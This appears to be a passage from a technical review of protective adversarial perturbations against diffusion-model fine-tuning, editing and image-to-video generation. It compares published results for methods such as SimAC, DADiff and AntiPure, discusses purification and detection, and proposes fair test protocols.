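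Another of their tests casts doubt on the idea that an unknown prompt is the main problem. When they tested with "a dslr portrait of sks person", Anti-DreamBooth reached an FDFR of 0.37 when its attack had used the other standard prompt and 0.40 when it had used the portrait prompt itself, so knowing the prompt added only 0.03. Anti-Diffusion reached 0.60, so most of its advantage must come from something other than better guesses about the prompt.

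Anti-Diffusion's advantage over Anti-DreamBooth also depends on how the customizer uses the picture. Against LoRA, both methods had an FDFR of 0.21, and ISM was 0.35 for Anti-Diffusion and 0.37 for Anti-DreamBooth. Against DiffEdit, which edits a picture without fine-tuning, the CLIP score between the edit and its prompt was 27.65 without protection, 26.69 with Anti-DreamBooth and 25.25 with Anti-Diffusion. That test used 50 picture-prompt pairs.

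### Was DADiff the first?

Tang and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that DADiff combined prompt-level and image-level attacks "for the first time". The abstract of the journal version leaves this out, which is wise, because several earlier image attacks had already worked on the prompt:

- *Towards Prompt-robust Face Privacy Protection via Adversarial Decoupling Augmentation Framework* (2023) targets the part of the model that merges text and picture, and includes an augmentation step meant to make the protection hold across prompts.
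- Son and colleagues optimized a text embedding in July 2024 before attacking an inpainting model through the image.
- PAP followed in August 2024, and Anti-Diffusion appeared in the same month as DADiff.

DADiff may well be the first to raise the loss through the prompt and use the result to guide an image attack, which is a narrower version of the claim. PAP and Anti-Diffusion tune the prompt to lower the loss, and Son and colleagues look for an embedding that represents the picture faithfully. MMP-Attack, by Yang and colleagues, had already done roughly the reverse of DADiff, using picture features to guide a change to the prompt.

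An image attack can be designed to weaken the prompt's influence without using an adversarial prompt. *Anti-Prompt* (2026) protects still pictures from models that turn them into videos. It optimizes the picture so that the text has less effect on the video, and adds an encoder attack with an uninformative target such as a black image.

### What a real two-input attack would need

All the protective methods above produce only an image. Two attacks with "multi-modal" in their names also don't optimize the prompt and image together. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) alters the prompt and, for image editing, the image too, but it uses a separate loss for each and combines them only when running the model. Wang, Ge and Wang optimize only the image.

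An attack that changes both the image and the prompt requires one party to control both, as someone testing an editing service does. The tester could search for a small change to the image and a small rewording of the prompt that together make an ordinary edit fail.

The changes to the prompt and the image must be optimized for the same loss, and the noise-prediction loss is a poor choice. If the picture shows a dog, changing the prompt from "a dog" to "a boat" raises this loss even if the model works perfectly. The tester should instead fix the request in advance, allow only rewordings that keep its meaning, and score the edited picture against the original request.

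The gradients for the picture and the prompt have different units, so adding them makes little sense. It is simpler to alternate:

1. Keep the prompt fixed and take several PGD steps on the picture.
2. Keep the picture fixed and use the prompt's gradient to rank possible replacement words.
3. Compute the actual loss for the best few candidates, over several noise draws, and keep a replacement only if the average loss rises.
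4. Repeat, and record how much each kind of step raises the loss for each call to the denoiser.

The record shows whether the attack's effect comes entirely from one input. If the attack computes its loss at single timesteps, the image and prompt steps should sample timesteps separately, because their gradients may be largest at different noise levels.

Steps 2 and 3 use real words throughout, because optimizing a continuous embedding and converting it to words at the end would probably fail. Son and colleagues found that continuous optimization quickly overfitted and drifted to adversarial solutions, but regularly replacing the embedding with the embeddings of real tokens kept it stable. Their evidence is a set of example pictures for inpainting, which they consider easier because the model also receives the unmasked part of the picture.

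Newer editing models may make a shared loss easier to compute. *DiE-VL* (2026) describes editors such as Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, in which a vision-language model processes the picture and the instruction together and passes its internal states to the diffusion model. A tester could measure how changes to the picture and the instruction affect those states without running the denoiser. But the encoded instruction depends on the picture, so these editors have no exact equivalent of DADiff's fixed prompt vector.

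The tester also needs control runs to find out whether combining the inputs helps:

| Run | Picture | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Original | Original |
| Picture only | Optimized with the original prompt | Original |
| Prompt only | Original | Optimized with the original picture |
| Separate attacks combined | From the picture-only run | From the prompt-only run |
| Joint attack | Optimized together with the prompt | Optimized together with the picture |

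Suppose an image-only attack makes 40% of edits fail, a prompt-only attack makes 50% fail, and no edit fails without an attack. If the two worked independently, combining them would make 70% fail, since 60% × 50% = 30% would survive both. A joint attack that made 65% fail would therefore do better than either attack alone without showing that the two inputs reinforce each other. Optimizing the image and prompt together is worth the extra work only if it makes more edits fail than combining the separate attacks, with the same limits on both changes and the same total number of denoiser calls.

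## Testing whether the attack holds outside the conditions it was built for

A protective perturbation has to work in conditions that its developer didn't choose. The plan below tests a perturbation meant to prevent customization. For one meant to prevent editing, the same plan applies with several editors and edit strengths in place of the fine-tuning methods.

| What to vary | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
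| Prompt and keyword | Fine-tune with an unexpected keyword and generate with at least five prompts | Unprotected pictures, same keyword and prompts |
| Model | Compute the perturbation on one model and customize another, then swap them | Both steps on the same model |
| Fine-tuning method | DreamBooth, LoRA and Textual Inversion | Unprotected pictures, same method |
| Image processing | JPEG compression, resizing, cropping and blur | Unprotected pictures, same processing |
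| Purification | At least two purifiers, one of them unknown to the protector | Unprotected pictures, same purifier |
| Budget and compute | Same pixel scale and same GPU time for every method | Random noise of the same strength |
| Visible damage | LPIPS, PSNR and a few people comparing pictures | Same measures for every baseline |

Each protected picture and its control should also share the same prompt and sampler's starting noise, as in *SPIN*, so that random differences between runs don't affect the comparison.

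Changing one row at a time takes few experiments, but it doesn't test combinations of changes. In tests on CelebA-HQ, Wang, Tan and colleagues computed SimAC perturbations on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and then changed one part of the customization at a time.

| Change | FDFR, training prompt | FDFR, "dslr portrait" | ISM, "dslr portrait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 97% | 0.12 |
| Keyword "t@t" | 81% | 54% | 0.23 |
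| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21% | 0.26 |
| LoRA | 83% | 47% | 0.20 |
| Custom Diffusion | 86% | 18% | 0.45 |

Custom Diffusion is a fine-tuning method that trains only the cross-attention weights. With the training prompt, the four changes appear to have almost no effect on the protection. Each one seriously weakens it when combined with the portrait prompt, even though the portrait prompt alone does not. A test plan should therefore end with a few runs that change the prompt, keyword, model and fine-tuning method together.

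Wang, Tan and colleagues point out that ISM stays fairly low, so the faces that appear may not look much like the person. This is reasonable for most of the rows, but the table has no ISM for unprotected photographs under the same changes, and LoRA might produce a weaker likeness even from those.

Transfer between models also depends on the direction. SimAC perturbations computed on version 1.4 kept an FDFR of 95% for the portrait prompt on version 2.1, compared with 21% from 2.1 to 1.4. DADiff also transferred better from version 1.5 to 2.1 than back, but in the same test Anti-DreamBooth transferred better from 2.1 to 1.5. A protector therefore can't assume the older model is the better surrogate.

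### Why baselines need to be rerun

The SimAC paper and the DADiff paper both report FDFR on VGGFace2 for "a dslr portrait of sks person":

| Protection | In the SimAC paper | In the DADiff paper |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 68% | 0% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 77% | 10% |
| SimAC | 96% | 22% |

All three methods do far worse in the second column, so a faulty copy of SimAC can't fully explain the drop. The setups also differ in several ways. Wang, Tan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a budget of 16/255 and about 50 people, while Tang and colleagues used version 1.5, a budget of 0.05 and 16 people.

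The budget probably isn't the main cause. In SimAC's own tests on CelebA-HQ, FDFR for the portrait prompt was 30% at 4/255, 75% at 8/255 and 97% at 16/255. If both papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 is 12.75/255, which should weaken SimAC only slightly. If only the DADiff paper uses a scale from −1 to 1, its budget is about 6.4/255, and SimAC should still score between 30% and 75%.

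The model version may explain part of the gap. SimAC's 22% is close to the 21% that the SimAC paper reports on version 1.4, although those perturbations were computed on version 2.1. But Anti-DreamBooth showed the opposite pattern in the DADiff experiments, where its average FDFR over two prompts was 45% on version 1.5 and 19% on version 2.1. The main cause therefore remains unclear.

Copying either number into a table would be misleading when comparing a new method with SimAC. It's better to run SimAC's code in its original setup first, check that it gives about 96%, and then run it in the new setup. If the first run doesn't reproduce that figure, the second is weak evidence about the method.

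### Checking the pixel scale

Many papers don't say whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, but the protected pictures usually give it away. PSNR is a measure of pixel-level similarity in decibels, and higher means more similar. If no pixel value moves by more than $b$ out of 255, then

$$\text{PSNR} \ge 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{b}.$$

If no pixel value changes by more than $b$ on a scale from 0 to 255, the PSNR is at least 24.1 dB for $b=16$ and 30.1 dB for $b=8$. In the comparison by Ye, Chen and Wang, the perturbations with a stated budget of 16/255 have a PSNR between 27.1 and 29.0 dB. Some values therefore changed by more than 8, so the 16/255 must refer to the ordinary scale from 0 to 1.

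The same stated budget can allow only half as large a perturbation if pixel values are scaled differently. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also use 16/255 in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, but on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

### An independent comparison

Ye, Chen and Wang tested eight protections in the same pipeline: AdvDM, ASPL, FSMG, SimAC, MetaCloak, Mist, PhotoGuard and score distillation. They used 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 groups of paintings from WikiArt, with four protected pictures in each group, and customized with DreamBooth. The table gives FID for the faces, where a higher score means stronger protection.

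| Protection | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 270 | 330 | 373 | 403 |
| ASPL | 289 | 339 | 381 | 417 |
| FSMG | 280 | 313 | 361 | 362 |
| SimAC | 324 | 356 | 377 | 393 |
| MetaCloak | 275 | 373 | 429 | 449 |
| Mist | 285 | 376 | 417 | 439 |
| PhotoGuard | 266 | 355 | 407 | 422 |
| Score distillation | 277 | 367 | 412 | 443 |

SimAC ranks first at the smallest budget and second to last at the largest, while MetaCloak rises from sixth to first. A comparison at a single budget could therefore put either method ahead of the other.

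It is less clear whether a perturbation of 4/255 protects pictures at all. In one table of the comparison, unprotected pictures have an FID of 283, higher than the scores of five of the eight methods. In another, they have an FID of 200, lower than all eight. The protected scores in the second table are exact averages of those in the first, so only the unprotected baseline is inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain why.

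The ranking also changes with the measure and the subject. Averaged over the four budgets, PhotoGuard does best on BRISQUE for faces, while faces generated under FSMG score better than those generated from clean pictures. On LIQE, another automatic quality score, ASPL does best and PhotoGuard worst. For paintings, score distillation has the highest FID at 414, but Mist, SimAC and PhotoGuard are within 8 points of it.

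Perturbations with the same budget can cause different amounts of visible damage. At 4/255, the LPIPS between original and protected pictures was 0.064 for MetaCloak and 0.121 for ASPL. At 16/255, SimAC had the lowest LPIPS at 0.389 and ASPL the highest at 0.463. One fair way to compare methods is to adjust each budget until LPIPS matches, then compare the protection. Compute should also be equal, especially when one of the methods uses a timestep ensemble.

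Ye, Chen and Wang attribute the large differences between people mostly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training photographs. Among 50 people whose photographs were unprotected, more consistent training sets gave better output on several measures. A tester should therefore compare each person's protected result with the same person's unprotected result. With a standard deviation of 0.3 across 16 people, the standard error of the average FDFR is 0.075, so a difference of 0.1 between two separate groups of this size could easily be chance.

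The comparison doesn't cover compression, purification, or a mismatch between the surrogate and the customized model, so its rankings apply only when someone customizes a model using the pictures exactly as published.

### How purification removes a perturbation

Diffusion-based purification is similar to editing a picture without requesting any change. It adds noise to the protected picture up to some timestep $t_p$, then denoises it with a diffusion model that takes no prompt. The added noise hides the perturbation, and the model fills in fine detail typical of natural pictures, but some of the real fine detail is lost.

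The purifier has an advantage because the noise it adds can be much larger than the attack's perturbation. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise at $t=100$ has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the perturbations tested by Yang, Cao and colleagues change no pixel by more than 0.063 on the same scale. Yang, Cao and colleagues purified one clean picture and its attacked copy 100 times each. The results varied far more from run to run than the clean picture differed from its attacked copy, and the two groups of results became harder to tell apart as $t_p$ rose.

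A gentler version adds only a little noise, up to about $t=10$, and repeats the process many times. This preserves more of the face, which matters to someone who wants to train a model on the image.

The protector could in principle include the purifier in the attack and backpropagate through it. Yang, Cao and colleagues found that tracking gradients through just five denoising steps of a 2 GB purifier took up to 25 GB of memory. Even with enough memory, purification is random, so it is hard to guarantee a precise pattern in the purified image.

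### AntiPure: attacking the purifier instead

AntiPure, the method of Yang, Cao and colleagues, is designed to make the purifier itself damage the picture rather than to keep a perturbation intact through purification. The aim is for the customizer to train on the damaged picture.

They give three reasons why this is harder than an ordinary image attack. The purifier works on pixels, so there is no fragile encoder to exploit. Nobody fine-tunes the purifier on the protected pictures, so its learned model of natural images stays intact. And it runs only at low timesteps, where the coarse structure is already settled.

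The attack draws timesteps only from the range the purifier uses and raises

$$L = L_{\text{noise}} + 0.5\,e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}L_{\text{freq}} + 0.5\,e^{-\|\epsilon_p(x_t,\,999)-\epsilon_p(x_t,\,t)\|^2},$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is the purifier's denoiser and $x_t$ the noisy picture. $L_{\text{freq}}$ measures high-frequency content in small patches of the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture. Raising it leaves a fine grid-like pattern.

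The last term is the wrong-timestep loss. The denoiser receives the same noisy picture twice, once with the correct timestep and once with 999, the timestep for almost pure noise. Its two predictions would normally differ. The attack makes them more similar, so that the denoiser can no longer use the timestep to determine what kind of correction to make.

The exponential term makes sense only if it uses the mean squared difference, which is probably what the code does. A 256 by 256 colour picture has 196,608 values, so if the two predictions differ by only 0.01 per value, the summed squared distance is about 20 and the term is about $2\times10^{-9}$. Its gradient would then be practically zero.

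The table shows DreamBooth results after 40 rounds of gentle purification.

| Protection | CelebA-HQ FID | CelebA-HQ ISM | VGGFace2 FID | VGGFace2 ISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 77.5 | 0.656 | 83.9 | 0.592 |
| Mist | 70.2 | 0.669 | 78.3 | 0.594 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 78.8 | 0.642 | 90.3 | 0.594 |
| SimAC | 67.4 | 0.673 | 75.2 | 0.605 |
| AntiPure | 81.2 | 0.611 | 90.8 | 0.548 |

AntiPure has the best score in every column, but the protection that remains after purification is weak. Without protection or purification, ISM on CelebA-HQ was 0.694, so AntiPure lowers it by only 0.08. FDFR was 0.10 or less for every method, so at least 90% of the generated pictures contain a detectable face. The experiment also doesn't include unprotected photographs that were purified for comparison. Purification itself removes detail, which may account for some of the remaining damage.

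SimAC does worse here than Anti-DreamBooth, the method it was designed to improve. Yang, Cao and colleagues think SimAC's smoother patterns are easier to remove. They also found that AntiPure gets stronger with more purification. Its ISM on CelebA-HQ (lower means stronger protection) fell from 0.636 after 10 rounds to 0.599 after 40, while Anti-DreamBooth's rose from 0.602 to 0.639. Anti-DreamBooth is therefore the better choice against a customizer who purifies only lightly.

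The wrong-timestep loss does little without the frequency loss. Adding it to the noise-prediction loss changed ISM from 0.629 to 0.649 on CelebA-HQ, which is slightly worse, and from 0.596 to 0.590 on VGGFace2. When the frequency loss was already included, adding the wrong-timestep loss lowered ISM by 0.014 and 0.017 on the two datasets and raised FID by about 16 on both. Using 700 instead of 999 as the wrong timestep made almost no difference, so the exact choice doesn't seem to matter.

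AntiPure remains effective after rotation, and it looked stronger after cropping. On VGGFace2, ISM fell from 0.548 to 0.481 and FDFR rose from 0.05 to 0.34. A control would help here too, because a model trained on tightly cropped faces may generate worse faces even without AntiPure.

AntiPure also assumes full access to the purifier's weights. The published tests don't show how well it works against a purifier the protector has never seen.

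### The evidence against relying on protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular tools for protecting artworks against style mimicry, some with millions of downloads, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They found that low-effort, off-the-shelf techniques significantly weakened the protections, and concluded from a user study that people could easily bypass all existing protections. Human judgements of whether a picture copies an artist's style measure the harm more directly than FID or BRISQUE.

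Later work had similar results. In the 2025 AntiPure experiments, the visible effects of older protections almost disappeared after enough purification. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and Balde, 2026) reports eight case studies covering six protection schemes. In these studies, general-purpose image models removed a wide range of perturbations, outperformed earlier attacks designed for the purpose, and left the pictures usable.

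Both papers say protections give a false sense of security. Their results don't rule out that a future perturbation will hold, but it would have to survive tools that appear after the picture is published.

People often defend perturbations by saying that they only need to make misuse harder, an aim reflected in the title of Salman and colleagues' PhotoGuard paper, "Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing". I don't find this very reassuring if the workarounds take little effort and no special skill. The argument is stronger when the misuse comes from people who download pictures in bulk and don't check whether they are protected.

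Researchers who build protections have mostly responded with new designs and more modest goals. Yang, Cao and colleagues accept that a perturbation can't realistically destroy the structure of a face once the image has been purified. They aim for artefacts that let people recognize a fake, and describe AntiPure as a complement to other protections. This is a weaker goal than Anti-DreamBooth's, since a fake with odd skin texture can still harm someone even if people recognize it as fake.

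Other designs change where the perturbation sits. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), DCT-Shield places it in frequency components that JPEG compression tends to keep. This is useful because many websites recompress uploads. Pleimling and colleagues want every new protection tested against general-purpose image models, and surviving compression doesn't show that a protection would pass that test.

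### Detecting a perturbed picture

Someone who runs an editing service might want to know whether an uploaded picture carries a perturbation. Yu, Ding and colleagues, in *DADet* (2025), propose a test for models that receive the picture as a clean condition, such as inpainting models:

1. Start from several different random noises and run the sampler only as far as $t=800$, which takes two steps of a ten-step schedule.
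2. Compute the model's estimate of the finished picture from each run.
3. Measure how far the estimates are from the uploaded picture, and how similar they are to each other.
4. Multiply the two measures and flag the picture if the product is above a threshold.

The early estimates from a clean upload resemble the picture but vary with the noise. Perturbing the upload moves the estimates away from the picture and makes them all look alike, because the perturbation outweighs the noise.

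This fits the earlier account of why attacks on a clean condition work best at high timesteps. Yu, Ding and colleagues found that the shift an attack caused in the latent at $t=400$ still pointed almost the same way as at the start. The cosine similarity was 0.91, compared with 0.28 for random disturbances of the same size, so the attack's small shifts add up instead of cancelling.

They tested PhotoGuard, MFA and a third attack at 8/255 and 16/255. The F1 score was at least 0.97 when the model generated variations of a picture, and ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 for inpainting. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that were perturbed) with recall (the share of perturbed pictures that were flagged). The threshold is set using 500 clean pictures and no examples of attacks, but it must be reset for each model. It was 4.4 for one inpainting model and 15.6 for another.

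These scores would look worse in everyday use. In the hardest cases, precision was 0.83 and recall about 0.84. If the test set was half clean and half perturbed, about 17% of clean pictures raised a false alarm. At that false-alarm rate, on a service where one upload in a hundred is perturbed, only about one in twenty flagged pictures would actually be perturbed.

Yu, Ding and colleagues also tried attacks optimized to avoid detection, and report that these became less effective as they became harder to detect. Detection can help someone protecting a picture if a service respects the perturbation and refuses the edit, but it could also prompt a user to purify the picture first.

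### What changes in diffusion transformers

Much of the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion's U-Net. SimAC and DADiff attack layers in its second half, and DisDiff uses its 16 by 16 attention maps. The transformers in newer models are plain stacks of blocks with no exact equivalent of the U-Net's second half, so a protector has to measure which blocks are useful to attack.

Attacks usually favor low timesteps, but this also fails in editors such as FLUX.1-Kontext, which receive the original picture as a clean reference. Shen, Cui and Yang found that particular transformer blocks carry most of the reference's influence, so their method, DeContext, weakens attention to the reference in those blocks.

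In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model ignore the reference doesn't really prevent the edit, because the model can still follow the instruction and draw a new picture. They instead increase attention to the reference in a few early blocks until the model merely reproduces its input. This reduced the average share of successful edits from 81.4% to 24.0%.

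The two methods need different measures of success. If the model ignores the reference, the result may no longer show the right person, which is what a portrait owner wants. If it copies the reference, the person is perfectly recognizable but the harmful edit doesn't happen. The second outcome would be a failure under ISM, and the first would be a failure under a measure of edit success. A test on these editors should therefore record both whether the edit happened and whether the person is recognizable.

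### Flow matching and few-step models

FLUX models use flow matching, which changes the timestep analysis. The noise level $u$ runs from 0 to 1, and the noisy latent is a straight mixture,

$$z_u = (1-u)\,z + u\,\epsilon .$$

The network predicts the difference $\epsilon - z$ instead of the noise. Its output implies an estimate $\hat z$ of the clean latent, and the training loss works out as

$$L = \frac{1}{u^2}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 .$$

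For noise prediction, the factor in front was the signal-to-noise ratio, which is nearly zero at high noise, but here the factor falls only to 1. If $\hat z$ barely changes with the perturbation, the gradient with respect to the latent is $\frac{2}{u^2}(z-\hat z)$, which doesn't vanish at high noise either.

The larger gradient isn't necessarily more useful, though, because its direction is unchanged. A search like SimAC's, which keeps timesteps with large gradients, could therefore keep some poor ones. Shen, Cui and Yang still measured larger gradients at low noise when they treated the picture as the noisy target, so the trend may hold even though the original explanation for it doesn't.

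Timestep numbers don't carry over directly from Stable Diffusion to flow-matching models. It is safer to match the signal-to-noise ratio, which for flow matching at time $u$ is $(1-u)^2/u^2$. Stable Diffusion's $t=100$ then corresponds to $u\approx0.26$, and $t=800$ to $u\approx0.84$.

Few-step models generate a picture in one to four steps, and published tests of protective perturbations on them are hard to find. Such a model calls the denoiser at only a few noise levels, so a perturbation optimized over 1,000 timesteps may be fitted mostly to levels that the model never uses. Errors also have fewer steps to build up. An attack on the encoder should lose little of its effect, because the encoder runs once however many steps the denoiser takes. Someone with an open few-step model could check these predictions in an afternoon.

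### Turning a photograph into a video

Image-to-video models use a photograph as the first frame and generate the rest. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested protections on two transformer models, CogVideoX and Open-Sora, and one U-Net model, DynamiCrafter. The table shows ISM on face videos, with a stated budget of 16/255 and 200 iterations for every method. Lower ISM means stronger protection.

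| Protection | CogVideoX | Open-Sora | DynamiCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.598 | 0.528 |
| AdvDM | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.269 |
| Mist | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.262 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.448 | 0.461 | 0.151 |

Anti-I2V removes 71% of the similarity on the U-Net model, but only 38% and 23% on the two transformers. The older methods show the same gap. The transformers may be harder to attack, but differences in the models' size, training data and encoder could also explain the gap.

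Anti-I2V differs from most attacks in two ways. It changes colour channels and low frequencies rather than fine detail in the ordinary red, green and blue values. It also pushes the network's internal features in the last three layers towards those of the third layer, whose features contain little information about what the picture shows. Vu and colleagues found meaningful features only after layer 19 in Open-Sora and layer 27 in CogVideoX, so layer numbers do not carry over from one model to another.

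Perturbations computed on CogVideoX worked almost as well on Open-Sora as those computed on Open-Sora itself, with an ISM of 0.467 (lower means a stronger attack). On DynamiCrafter they scored 0.294, much worse than the 0.151 from a direct attack and slightly worse than Mist's 0.289. Transfer therefore looks easier between two transformers than from a transformer to a U-Net, at least for these models.

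On CogVideoX, JPEG compression hardly weakened Anti-I2V, raising ISM from 0.46 to 0.47. Repeated gentle purification raised it only to 0.49 but restored about half of the lost video quality. A stronger purifier lowered ISM to 0.33, and it also lowered the score for a version of the attack that works in ordinary pixel values from 0.55 to 0.33. The purifier had probably altered the face so much that the perturbation no longer mattered, so the low scores may not reflect better protection. Running the purifier on unprotected photographs would show whether this is right.
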